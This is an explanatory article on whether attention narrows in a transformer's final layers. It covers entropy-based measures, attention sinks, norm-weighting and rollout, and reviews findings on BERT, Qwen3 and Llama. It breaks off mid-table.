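# How narrowly attention is focused in the last layers of a transformer, and what that says about how the output is formed

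## What does it mean for attention to narrow in the last layers?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. It receives a text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It processes the text through a stack of layers, from 16 in a small open model to roughly 120 in a large one. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every position in the text draw information from the positions before it. Each layer has several attention heads that do this in parallel. At each position, a head's weights on the tokens it can read add up to one. The head may spread this weight over hundreds of tokens or place nearly all of it on one.

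Attention narrows when most of its weight falls on a few positions, regardless of which ones. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Growing Transformer*, are among those who report narrowing in the last layers, just before the model outputs its prediction; other studies find no change there, or a broadening. Because of how a transformer computes, attention weights alone cannot establish that this narrowing is the moment when the model picks out the few words that settle its answer.

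### From tokens to a prediction

Most transformer language models produce text one token at a time, and each position has access only to itself and earlier positions. An embedding table turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. This vector is the starting value of the position's residual stream, the running state to which every later component adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own, and a layer's addition stays in it unless a later layer cancels it.

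Each layer adds to the residual stream twice. First, the attention heads add information from other positions. Then the feed-forward layer, working on each position separately, multiplies the state by a matrix, applies a non-linear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the stream. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes heads as carrying information across residual streams and feed-forward layers as processing it within one. A normalisation step rescales the state before the attention heads and again before the feed-forward layer.

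After the last layer, the model normalises the state at the last input token once more and multiplies it by an output matrix. This gives one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The model samples a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

Only the final position's state enters that last multiplication, so an earlier word can affect the prediction only if attention has carried information from it to the final position, directly or through positions in between. Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, just an embedding and an output matrix. Without attention, the best this model can do is reproduce how often one token follows another, as "Obama" follows "Barack".

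### What a head reads and what it writes

A head computes a query vector at the position that is reading, and a key vector and a value vector at every position it may read from. The dot product of query and key gives a score for each pair, and softmax converts the scores into attention weights. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly simplified, the weight that query position *i* gives to key position *j* is

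$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})}$$

where $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors. The sum stops at *i* because of the causal mask, the rule that hides later positions. Since the scores pass through an exponential, differences between them become ratios between weights: a lead of 1 gives a token 2.7 times the weight of its rival, and a lead of 4 gives it 55 times the weight. No weight ever reaches exactly zero.

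The head then adds the following vector to the residual stream at position *i*:

$$\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,x_j W_V W_O$$

Here $x_j$ is the state at position *j* on entry to the layer, $W_V$ turns it into a value vector, and the output matrix $W_O$ turns the value into a vector that can be added to the residual stream. The queries and keys therefore determine where the head reads, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it writes.

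Elhage and colleagues stress that these two operations are separable, and they offer a thought experiment. If we run a model that has only attention layers, record its attention weights, and run it again with those weights frozen, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens. All the nonlinearity was in the choice of where to read. The separation also causes errors in their one-layer models. A head that raises the probability of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise that of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because the word at the reading position, "in" or "at", affects only how much weight "keep" receives, not what the head writes from it.

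Attention weights show where a head reads, but not the content or size of what it writes. Ferrando and colleagues list ignoring size as a known limitation of analyses based on weights alone.

Heads in a layer work independently and add their outputs to the stream. Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model from Alibaba, has 28 layers of 16 heads, which makes 448 separate sets of attention weights at every position. Any statement about "the attention of a layer" summarises the weights of all its heads, usually as an average.

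### A five-token example

Many real heads put much of their weight on an attention sink, a token that carries little meaning and is usually the first in the text. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) coined the term and attributes sinks to softmax, which makes a head distribute all of its attention even when no earlier token matches the query well. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) found almost 80 per cent of the attention on the opening token in a typical prompt to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and argues that such a head does almost nothing because that token's value vector is small.

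Take the prompt "France's capital is", split into five tokens: a start-of-text marker, "France", "'s", "capital" and "is". The final position is "is", and the next token should be "Paris". Suppose one head writes vectors of two numbers. The first raises the logits of words connected with France, and the second raises those of capital cities. The numbers are invented, but the start marker's vector is small because *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's values are much smaller than those of other tokens.

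| Token | Vector written at full weight | Broad weights | Narrow, on "France" | Narrow, on the start marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start marker | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.177 | 0.017 | 0.932 |
| France | (4, 0) | 0.292 | 0.932 | 0.017 |
| 's | (0, 1) | 0.177 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| capital | (0, 4) | 0.177 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| is | (1, 1) | 0.177 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| **Head writes** | | **(1.36, 1.08)** | **(3.75, 0.10)** | **(0.18, 0.20)** |

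The broad weights result when "France" scores 0.5 and every other token scores 0, and the narrow weights result when the favoured token scores 4 instead. Both narrow columns contain the same five weights in a different order, so any measure of spread, including the entropy that most studies use, is the same for both. Yet the head's output vector is about 14 times longer when it attends mostly to "France" than when it attends mostly to the start marker.

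Narrowing attention to "France" helps "Paris" against one rival and hurts it against another. Suppose the logit of "Paris" is the sum of the two numbers, that of "Lyon" is the first number alone, and that of "Rome" is the second alone. With broad weights, the head puts "Paris" ahead of "Rome" by 1.36 and ahead of "Lyon" by 1.08. With narrow weights, the lead over "Rome" grows to 3.75, but the lead over "Lyon" shrinks to 0.10 because the head takes almost nothing from "capital". Another head would have to supply that information. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) works through a similar case with the tokens "refund", "order" and "please", and adds a caution that also applies here: the output of a single head is an internal sub-step, and the state that yields the prediction emerges only after many layers and heads.

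### The last chance to read from the context

A head in layer 20 reads the other positions as they are when they enter layer 20. It cannot read their layer 25 states, even though during generation the model already keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens for all layers in memory (the KV cache). The blogger nostalgebraist, in *information flow in transformers*, explains that this restriction lets the model process all positions of a training text in parallel, because no position has to wait for another to finish. As a result, later layers read more processed material but have less computation after them to use it, and the last layers have hardly any.

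The restriction seems to have drawbacks in practice. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* notes that a head may have to compute something that an earlier position also computes, because the earlier position does so at a layer too high for the head to read. *Turbo Connection* (2026) loosens the restriction by adding links from higher layers at one token to lower layers at the next, and reports significant gains on logical reasoning tasks.

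Attention in the last layer is the final position's last opportunity to take in information from earlier positions. It reads their states as the previous layer left them, so whatever those positions compute in the last layer itself cannot reach the final position. The remaining steps are a feed-forward layer, the last normalisation and the output matrix, which operate on the final position's state alone. A fact from the context therefore plays no part in the prediction unless a head in some layer has already brought it to the final position.

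In the last layer, therefore, only the query at the final position matters for the next token. Attention at the other positions contributes to the predictions made at those positions, so a study that averages over all positions mostly measures attention that doesn't affect the next token. Chen and colleagues measure only the final position, partly because the model brings the preceding context together there to produce the next-token distribution.

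Late heads also affect the output more directly than early ones. Ferrando and colleagues show that, normalisation aside, the logits are the sum of one term from the final token's embedding, one from each head and one from each feed-forward layer. A head in the last layer affects the logits only through its own term and the feed-forward layer directly above it, whereas a head in layer 3 also affects them through all the later layers that use its output. The description of the last layer is approximately true of the late layers as a group, meaning roughly the last 15 per cent of the stack, or four layers out of 28.

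The last chance to use the context need not be important, however. The final position has already attended to the context in every earlier layer, and its residual stream may hold everything the prediction requires. Late heads may then have nothing left to retrieve, and a sink would be a natural place for their attention.

### Neighbouring ideas

Here, attention narrows when a head at a given query position concentrates its weight on fewer positions in the text. This is different from a prediction depending on a small number of components. *Transformer Stages* (Kowshik and Loftus, 2024) summarises an experiment in which a model has to choose between a fact it has learned and a contrary statement in the prompt. Experimenters increased two attention values in GPT-2 small and three in Pythia-6.9B, which raised the rate of factual answers from 4 to 50 per cent. A few heads can therefore greatly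 influence the output, even if each spreads its weight widely. Conversely, a layer of 16 heads that each read a single token may still draw on 16 different tokens.

The model's internal states can also become compressed. Kowshik and Loftus describe measurements on models whose states consist of 4,096 numbers but vary along only about ten dimensions. This compression is a property of the vectors in the residual stream, not of the attention weights. It is easy to confuse with narrow attention because researchers describe both using entropy and because both can have the same cause. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) finds that compression and attention sinks emerge together when the first token's state develops extremely large values, known as massive activations. The paper places the compression in the middle layers and proposes that "selective refinement" takes over in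 the late ones.

Kowshik and Loftus also report a four-stage account of the transformer by Vedang Lad, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark. In the final stage, called "residual sharpening", the prediction becomes sharper as the last layers suppress irrelevant features and calibrate confidence.

### Three separate claims

Saying that a model "focuses" in its last layers may mean only that late attention is concentrated, with most of the weight in late heads on a few positions. Researchers can check this by recording the weights. A stronger claim is that late attention is selective, meaning that those few positions hold information relevant to the prediction. As the two narrow columns in the example show, the weights alone cannot establish this, so researchers must also look at which tokens receive the weight and what the head writes from them. A further claim is that the output depends on late attention.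 Even a head that reads only "France" may be dispensable if an earlier layer has already brought "France" to the final position. To test for dependence, researchers need an intervention such as ablation, in which they remove or replace a component's output and see whether the prediction changes.

A head can attend narrowly without being especially important to the model's output. Chen and colleagues searched Qwen3-0.6B for heads whose attention stayed extremely narrow across 11 different tasks and found three, two of them in late layers (25 and 28 of 28). These heads mostly showed sink behaviour or attended to nearby tokens. Disabling all three lowered the score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, from 27 to 25, while disabling randomly chosen sets of three heads gave similar scores of 25 and 23. Disabling four heads with consistently broad attention lowered the score to 5, but those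 four are all in the first two layers, so the larger drop may be due as much to their depth as to their broad attention.

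## How is the sharpness of attention measured?

Chen and colleagues call a head of Qwen3-0.6B narrow if its attention entropy, on a scale from 0 to 1, stays below 0.06 on all 11 tasks, and broad if it stays above 0.5. Other researchers use different scales, measure at different positions in the text and average over heads differently. These choices can determine whether a model's last layers appear to narrow.

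### Entropy and its relatives

Take one head at one query position, with weights $a_1,\dots,a_n$ on the *n* tokens it can read. Its attention entropy is

$$H=-\sum_{j=1}^{n}a_j\ln a_j$$

where a weight of zero contributes nothing. The entropy is 0 when one token holds all the weight, and it reaches its maximum, ln *n*, when every token holds the same amount. The unit is the nat, because the logarithm is natural. Few people have a feeling for nats, so it helps to convert them into an effective number of tokens:

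$$N_{\text{eff}}=e^{H}$$

This is how many equally weighted tokens would give the same entropy.

Suppose a head can read eight tokens. If each has a weight of 0.125, the entropy is ln 8, or 2.08 nats, and the effective number is 8. If the first token has a weight of 0.93 and each of the other seven has 0.01, the entropy falls to 0.39 nats and the effective number to about 1.5. The seven tokens that share 7 per cent of the weight contribute 0.32 of those 0.39 nats, and the first token contributes the other 0.07.

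Entropy is sensitive to very small weights, and in a long text there can be enough of them to largely determine its value. A head that puts half its weight on one token and spreads the other half evenly over 10,000 others has an effective number of tokens of 200, although most people looking at its attention map would see it as focused on one token.

The ceiling of ln *n* grows with the text, so Chen and colleagues divide by it:

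$$E=\frac{H}{\ln n}$$

The result always lies between 0 and 1, and the narrow head in the example scores 0.19. However, the division does not make scores comparable between texts of different lengths. Rearranging the formula gives $N_{\text{eff}}=n^{E}$, so at a score of 0.5 the effective number of tokens is the square root of the total number. The benchmarks in that study range from 78 to 3,760 tokens in average length, so the cut-off of 0.5 for a broad head corresponds to about 9 effective tokens on the shortest and 61 on the longest. A head that always spreads its attention evenly over exactly five tokens would score 0.37 on the shortest and 0.20 on the longest.

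Two simpler measures, the largest weight $a_{\max}$ and the top-*k* mass (the sum of the *k* largest weights), ignore how the remaining weight is distributed. Both are easy to interpret, but if the largest weight is 0.93, the other 7 per cent could lie on one token or on thousands, and the top-*k* mass depends on an arbitrary *k*. A head that spreads its weight evenly over ten tokens has a top-10 mass of 1 and a top-5 mass of 0.5. Another measure is the number of tokens needed to reach a fixed share of the weight. In their attention maps, Chen and colleagues highlight the tokens that receive the top 50 per cent of the final position's weight. In the eight-token example, that would be four tokens for the uniform head and one for the narrow head.

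The Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income, compares every pair of weights:

$$G=\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}|a_i-a_j|$$

The Gini coefficient is 0 for uniform weights and (*n* − 1)/*n* when one token has all the weight. The narrow head scores 0.81, out of a maximum of 0.875. In long texts, the coefficient barely separates narrow heads from broader ones because it counts every token the head could have attended to. Among 1,000 tokens, a head that attends to only one scores 0.999, and a head that attends evenly to ten scores 0.990. Adding tokens with zero weight also raises the coefficient, while the entropy stays the same.

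### Sink score and sink rate

Whereas the measures so far ignore which tokens hold the weight, the sink score concerns one chosen token. For token *k* in a text of *T* tokens, *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* averages the weight that the token receives from every position able to read it:

$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{T-k+1}\sum_{i=k}^{T}a_{ik}$$

The sink rate is the share of heads whose score for a chosen token, usually the first, exceeds a threshold, usually 0.3. That paper reports one rate for a whole model. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* calculates a rate for each layer, which shows how the rate changes with depth.

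*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* acknowledges that there is no principled way to choose the threshold for the sink rate, and settles on 0.3 as strict but not too sensitive to the length of the text. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) repeats its comparisons at thresholds from 0.2 to 0.5 and finds the same overall trends. A more serious limitation is that the rate only counts the heads above the threshold. Scores of 0.31 and 0.95 count equally, so two layers can have the same sink rate with very different amounts of weight on the first token.

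Text length matters here too. The first position can attend only to itself, so it always gives itself a weight of 1, and the next few positions have few other tokens to attend to. In a text of eight tokens, a head that spreads its weight evenly at every position gives the first token an average weight of 0.34, enough to count as a sink head at the usual threshold. At 64 tokens, the average falls to 0.07. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* therefore recommends a fixed length and uses 64 tokens.

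The range of positions also affects the measured sink rate. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) reports sink rates for ranges starting at positions 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. In a model with few sinks, the rate rises from 2.3 to 4.8 per cent between the first range and the last, while in a model trained to have strong sinks it stays between 92 and 97 per cent.

A score for the first token can also miss sinks. In Mistral-7B, the sink rate is 97 per cent on ordinary text and zero on a text that repeats a single token. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* explains that the repeated tokens all acquire the same internal state, so the attention that would have gone to one sink spreads across them. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) initially treated the first position as the sink in the image generator SD3, but that position received the most attention less than 0.1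 per cent of the time, so the paper switched to identifying the sink from the attention weights.

*First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) applies the score and the 0.3 threshold to Mamba, which has no softmax attention, by deriving equivalent weights for 200 of the 4,096 channels in each layer. The threshold was chosen for softmax weights, so it may not indicate the same degree of concentration in Mamba.

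### Setting the sink aside

The head described earlier, with 0.93 of its weight on the first token, spreads the rest evenly over the other seven tokens. If we drop the first token and rescale the other weights so that they add up to one, each becomes 1/7. The entropy is then 1.95 nats and the effective number is 7, the maximum for seven tokens, so this head counts as narrow only if the first token is included.

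The entropy formula shows how much the sink matters. If a head places a share *s* of its weight on the sink, its entropy splits into two parts:

$$H=h(s)+(1-s)\,H_{\text{rest}}$$

Here $h(s)=-s\ln s-(1-s)\ln(1-s)$ is the entropy of the split between the sink and everything else, and $H_{\text{rest}}$ is the entropy of the remaining weights after rescaling. When *s* is 0.93, only 7 per cent of $H_{\text{rest}}$ is added to the total. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the total would be 0.25 nats (1.3 effective tokens) if all the remaining weight fell on one token, and 0.74 nats (2.1 effective tokens) if it were spread evenly over the other 999.

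In a layer full of sink heads, entropy therefore mostly depends on how much attention goes to the first token. If entropy rises from one layer to the next, the heads may just be giving the first token less weight, and their attention to the rest of the text may even be more selective.

Removing the sink can distort a layer average. If a head puts 0.999 of its weight on the sink, rescaling the remaining 0.001 to sum to 1 enlarges it a thousandfold. The head then counts as much in the average as one that never used the sink. A study that removes sinks should therefore report how much weight it removed.

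A paper that leaves out some tokens should also state whether it rescaled the remaining weights. *CAKE* (Qin, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses a sum of entropies to decide how much of the KV cache each layer may keep. It takes the weights from a window of recent query positions and leaves out the keys inside that window, but its formula does not rescale the weights that remain. In the eight-token example, dropping the first token without rescaling would give 0.32 instead of 1.95. Omitting the rescaling makes sense for allocating memory, because a layer that gives little weight to older tokens has less need to store them, but the result is not comparable with an ordinary attention entropy.

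### Weighting attention by what the head writes

We can measure how much each token contributes to the head's output instead of deciding which tokens are sinks. Suppose the first token's value vector has length 0.02 after the output matrix transforms it, and the other seven have length 1. The first token has an attention weight of 0.93, so it contributes a vector of length 0.93 × 0.02, or 0.019. The others contribute 0.01 each, or 0.07 in total. These seven tokens therefore supply 79 per cent of the total length of the contributions, although they receive only 7 per cent of the attention weight.

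Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, propose this norm-weighted measure. In the notation used so far, and leaving out a bias term, the contribution of token *j* at position *i* is

$$c_{ij}=\lVert a_{ij}\,x_jW_VW_O\rVert$$

where the double bars stand for the length of a vector. Dividing each contribution by their sum gives shares that add up to one, and any of the earlier measures can then summarise those shares.

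| Measure | Uniform | 0.93 on the first token | First token dropped | Norm-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (nats) | 2.08 | 0.39 | 1.95 | 2.05 |
| Entropy / ln *n* | 1 | 0.19 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Effective number of tokens | 8 | 1.5 | 7 | 7.8 |
| Largest weight or share | 0.13 | 0.93 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Top-2 mass | 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Gini coefficient | 0 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.08 |

The last three columns describe the same head. It draws on about one and a half tokens when measured by its attention weights, but nearly eight when measured by its output.

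Kobayashi and colleagues tested the idea on 992 extracts from Wikipedia using BERT, an older model in which every position can read the whole text. They confirmed an earlier finding that BERT's heads give large weights to punctuation and to the separator markers between passages, but found that the vectors those weights multiply were small. For the separator, weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the two largely cancelled out. For ordinary tokens, the correlation was −0.06. The lengths typically varied by about 22 per cent around a head's average, which suggests that attention weights are a tolerable guide for ordinary words but a poor one for sinks.

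Rarer words also had longer vectors. The rank correlation between a word's frequency rank and its vector length was 0.75, compared with 0.06 for its attention weight. BERT therefore reduces the influence of common words mainly through shorter vectors. In a German-to-English translation model, the norm-weighted measure also matched source words to their translations more accurately than the weights did.

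These experiments do not cover the decoder models that produce most text today, but the first tokens in LLaMA3-8B have small value vectors, which suggests the same conclusion. Chen and colleagues use a related measure on a decoder, multiplying each attention weight by the length of the value vector, measured before the output matrix transforms it. That matrix can stretch some directions and shrink others, so the two methods may give different results.

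Norm-weighting still ignores direction. The seven small vectors in the example add up to a length of 0.07 only if they all point the same way. If they were at right angles to one another, the total length would be 0.026, and if they pointed in opposing directions, they could cancel out completely. Norm-weighting also can't distinguish "France" from "capital" in the earlier five-token example, because their vectors were equally long.

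### Which positions and which heads?

Researchers disagree about which positions to measure. Chen and colleagues favor measuring only the final position, partly because of its role in the prediction. They also cite earlier evidence that entropy rises smoothly along a text, which would make the final position a stable summary, and point out that processing one position takes less computation than processing all of them.

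*Knowledge Entropy Decay During Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) instead averages over all positions and heads, then sums over the layers. This suits its purpose of following a whole model through training, but the total cannot show where in the model attention is narrow. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* also averages over all positions to compute what it calls a mixing score.

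Entropy averaged over all positions is lower than entropy at the final position because early positions have few tokens to attend to, which limits their entropy. With eight tokens and uniform attention throughout, the average is 1.33 nats, compared with 2.08 at the final position. In long texts, the maximum possible average is about one nat below the maximum at the final position. This affects every layer equally and need not distort the shape of a profile across layers, but it prevents comparison between studies that average over all positions and studies that use only the final one.

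The shape can also change, because heads may behave differently where the model is about to answer. But measuring only the final position gives one observation per head and prompt, and that observation may depend on whether the prompt ends in a question mark, a colon or a word. A reliable profile therefore needs many prompts with varied endings.

*A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues, 2026) compares three kinds of model on grid puzzles and does not measure attention entropy the same way in all of them. For two, it averages the entropy over the positions that contain the test puzzle. For the third, which has a separate encoder and decoder, it uses the attention from the first decoder position to the encoder's output, keeping only the weights on the test puzzle's tokens and rescaling them. These entropy values are not comparable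 because the query positions, the available tokens and the type of attention all differ, so the paper instead compares how entropy varies across layers. It also cautions that low entropy indicates concentrated attention rather than better reasoning.

A separate problem is that averaging the heads' weights before computing entropy can make narrow attention look broad. If a layer has two heads, and one always puts all its weight on the first token of a sentence while the other always puts all its weight on the fifth, each head has an entropy of 0, so the average entropy is 0. Averaging their weights first gives 0.5 on each of the two tokens and an entropy of 0.69 nats, or two effective tokens.

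The entropy of the averaged weights is never lower than the average of the heads' entropies. The gap grows as the heads attend to different tokens, up to the logarithm of the number of heads, which is 2.77 nats for a layer of 16. If the heads in a late layer each concentrate on a different token, the average of their entropies falls, while the entropy of their averaged weights may rise. To measure how narrowly individual heads attend, we need to compute each head's entropy and then average, as Chen and colleagues do. Averaging the weights first measures how widely the layer as a whole attends.

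Even the per-head average can match none of the heads in a layer. If half the heads each attend to one token and the other half attend evenly to 100, the mean entropy corresponds to 10 effective tokens, while the mean of the effective numbers is 50.5. Reporting the spread across heads avoids this ambiguity.

### Context length and sliding windows

Longer texts change the weights as well as the scale. In the earlier five-token example, a lead of 4 in the attention scores gave "France" a weight of 0.93. Among 1,000 tokens, the same lead over all the others would give it only 0.05. Real models can produce larger leads in longer texts, so the weight need not fall this far. Still, a profile from 80-token arithmetic problems and one from 3,000-token documents may differ even if the model treats the relevant words in the same way.

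Some models also restrict certain layers to a sliding window, in which a position can read only a fixed number of recent tokens. This lowers the maximum entropy those layers can reach. In a text of 16,384 tokens, the maximum is 9.70 nats for a layer with full attention and 6.93 nats for a layer with a window of 1,024 tokens. If a model alternates between the two kinds of layer, its entropy may rise and fall from one layer to the next, and its last layer may look narrow only because it has a window.

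Dividing a head's attention entropy by the logarithm of the number of tokens it can read gives windowed and full-attention layers the same maximum. The layers are still not equivalent, because a windowed head cannot attend to the first token once the text is longer than the window. Its first-token sink score will then be low even if the head would otherwise have given that token a lot of weight. It is safest to plot the two kinds of layer as separate curves.

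### Attention rollout

The measures above treat each layer in isolation. But by the late layers, the state at each position contains information from many other tokens, so a head that attends only to the position of "France" may also take in information from the rest of the sentence. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) introduced attention rollout to trace attention back to the original tokens.

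For each layer, rollout averages the attention weights over the heads to get a matrix $\bar A$. It then mixes this matrix with the identity matrix *I*, which stands for the information that each position keeps in its residual stream:

$$\hat A_\ell=0.5\,\bar A_\ell+0.5\,I,\qquad R_\ell=\hat A_\ell\,\hat A_{\ell-1}\cdots\hat A_1$$

Multiplying the matrices adds up all the paths through which a token could have reached a position. The same paper proposes a variant, attention flow, which treats the weights as pipe capacities and calculates how much could pass through the pipes.

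To test the methods, Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer model to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They then blanked out each input token in turn and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. In the last layer, the raw attention weights had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with these changes, compared with 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. Rollout and flow had a much smaller advantage in a sentiment classifier based on DistilBERT, where the researchers used a different measure of importance. No correlation in that test exceeded 0.14.

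Both test models let every position read the whole text. Abnar and Zuidema warn that in a decoder, where later tokens are hidden, rollout and flow favour the earliest tokens unless the analysis corrects for how many positions can read each one. For example, suppose every head in a 28-layer decoder spreads its weight evenly over all available tokens. For a text of eight tokens, rollout assigns 99.8 per cent of the final position's attention to the first token, so a rollout map would show a sink there even though no head has one. This happens because the first position reads only itself, so any share that reaches it stays there, and each further layer adds more.

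Rollout also has the problem of averaging weights across heads, and it ignores the size of the value vectors. It is still used for image models. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) applies it to a vision transformer and notes that it traces contributions regardless of which class the model predicts. Its main limitation for measuring whether attention narrows in the last layers is that each value accumulates attention from all the earlier layers, so rollout can be sharp at layer 28 even if attention in that layer is broad.

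### A protocol for a layer profile

The following steps would give a profile that other researchers could reproduce and set beside their own.

1. Name the exact model and state how many tokens each layer can read. Keep layers with sliding windows separate from layers with full attention.
2. Use at least 100 prompts from each of several kinds of text, cut to the same number of tokens and with varied endings. Repeat the measurement at a second, much longer length. State whether the prompts begin with a start-of-text marker.
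3. Record the weights of every head at the final position. If an average over all positions is also of interest, plot it separately.
4. Calculate the entropy of each head in nats, then average over heads and prompts. Report the quartiles across heads, the number of readable tokens and the mean largest weight, so that others can convert between scales.
5. Calculate the entropy of the averaged weights as well. The gap between this curve and the per-head curve shows how far the heads in a layer read different tokens.
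6. Identify sinks from the weights rather than assuming that the first token is the only one. Plot the share of weight they receive in each layer, then remove them, rescale and plot the entropy of what remains.
7. Repeat the calculation with norm-weighted shares, including the output matrix. If late attention is narrow by weight but broad by this measure, sinks probably account for much of the narrowing.
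8. Run the same procedure on random tokens. In LLaMA3-8B, *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* found sinks in 91 per cent of heads on random tokens and 99 per cent on ordinary text, so a large part of a profile may have nothing to do with what the text means.

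## Does attention in fact narrow in the last layers?

In most of the text-generating models that researchers have profiled, attention narrows just before the output, usually after widening a few layers earlier. By contrast, in the last layer of BERT, an older model that reads a whole text at once, the position that summarises the text draws on about 49 effective tokens out of at most 128.

### BERT reads broadly at the end

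BERT's developers trained it to fill in hidden words and to judge whether the second of two passages follows the first in the original text. Every input starts with a classification token, and a separator token follows each passage. The model uses the classification token's state in the last layer to judge whether the second passage follows the first.

Clark and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, recorded the attention of all 144 heads in BERT-base (12 layers of 12) on 1,000 Wikipedia extracts of up to 128 tokens. They calculated each head's average entropy and found that some heads, especially in the lower layers, attend very broadly, typically putting at most 10 per cent of their weight on any one word. A head whose largest weight is 0.1 attends to an effective number of at least ten tokens, and Clark and colleagues describe the output of these broad heads as roughly a bag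 of vectors, a blend of the whole sentence.

They then repeated the measurement at the classification token alone. In most layers the result was very close to the average over all positions, but in the last layer it was 3.89 nats, or 80 per cent of the maximum for 128 tokens. They attribute this to the classification token having to gather information from the entire input for the judgement about the two passages. This is plausible, and the natural way to test it would be to repeat the measurement on a model of the same design trained without that task.

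The classification token is BERT's nearest counterpart to the final position in a decoder, because BERT's classification is computed from that one state. In the last layer, this token's attention is spread broadly across the text.

In the middle layers, 6 to 10, over half of all attention goes to separator tokens. Most extracts contain two separators, and each would receive about 1/128 of the weight if heads spread their attention evenly. This concentration on separators keeps the entropy of those layers down, however their heads distribute the remaining weight.

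Ballout, Krumnack and colleagues (2023), in *Opening the Black Box*, found a similar broadening after fine-tuning the same version of BERT on nested arithmetic. A typical problem is to find the largest of several numbers, some of which are the results of smaller problems in brackets, and the answer is always a single digit. Attention entropy was lowest mostly in layers 6 to 11, and attention was broad again in layer 12.

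Their attention maps suggest why the earlier layers are narrow. In layer 6, the numbers attended mainly to the operator of their own bracket. In layer 10, attention went to the result of each bracket. One problem asked for the first item in the list 2, 3, max(1, 5, 6, 1, 2), 0, min(1, 0, 2). The tokens that received the most attention in layer 10 were 2, 3, 6, 0 and 0, which is the list with its brackets evaluated, and the 2 that answers the problem received the most. Layer 12 still gave much of its attention to the correct answer but also attended to irrelevant digits, so selective attention was clearest in layer 10, two layers before the end.

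Ballout and colleagues suggest that the last layer attends broadly to piece the tokens together. They also tested fine-tuning only one layer at a time, along with the normalisation steps. On an easier version of the task, accuracy was 86.1 per cent when they trained layer 10, 80.8 per cent when they trained layer 12 and 95.1 per cent when they trained the whole model. On the original version, the figures were 54.5, 52.8 and 61.6 per cent. They see this as support for the special role of layer 10, but layer 10 has an advantage however sharp its attention is, because two more layers can still process its output.

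The evidence for this entropy profile is thin because it comes from three sequences, two short and one long, although the attention maps are consistent with it.

### A rise and a final fall in small decoders

Chen and colleagues give the most detailed profile of the final position. They used three base models, which have not been further trained as assistants: Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-1.7B (which has the same number of layers and heads), and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B (16 layers of 32 heads). They took 100 examples from each of 11 tasks, including school mathematics, programming and questions about long documents, and averaged the normalised entropy over the heads in each layer.

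The profiles have the same shape in all three models and on every task. Entropy drops steeply in the first layers. In the middle layers it rises gradually, then declines steadily. It rises again in the deep layers, then falls a final time just before the output.

The last layer is therefore narrower than the layers shortly before it, but not necessarily narrower than the narrowest layers earlier in the stack. The late layers make up only four of 28 layers in the Qwen models and two or three of 16 in Llama, so an average over them could mix part of the widening with the final narrowing and show no change.

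The agreement between tasks is impressive, given how much their inputs differ in length. Chen and colleagues conclude that the profile is an intrinsic property of the architecture. As further evidence, they compare maps of every head's entropy. The maps for the two Qwen models are strikingly similar, even though the larger model's states are twice as wide. The map for Llama looks different. However, the two Qwen models share a developer as well as the same number of layers and heads, so the similarity could also come from how Alibaba trained them.

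Chen and colleagues trained a 16-layer, 573-million-parameter model based on Llama's design and tracked how these differences developed. Early in training, entropy fell in every layer, while the order of the layers from broad to narrow hardly changed. Differences between heads in the same layer surged early and then shrank in deep layers, but grew slowly throughout training in shallow ones. The exception was layer 1, where all the heads kept spreading their attention almost evenly until the end.

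The layer averages hide a lot of variation. The cut-off for a narrow head is a normalised entropy of 0.06, which corresponds to 1.3 effective tokens in the shortest task and 1.6 in the longest. In Qwen3-0.6B, three heads are consistently narrow and four are consistently broad, while the other 441 lie between the cut-offs or change with the task. The final decline in that model is therefore a shift in the average of many heads.

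### Do the narrow heads matter more than the broad ones?

Chen and colleagues argue that broad heads matter more than narrow ones. They disabled heads in Qwen3-0.6B and tested the model on MATH-500 and four other tasks, with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini grading the answers.

| Task | All heads on | Four broad heads off | Three narrow heads off | Four random heads off (two sets) | Three random heads off (two sets) |
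|---|---|---|---|---|---|
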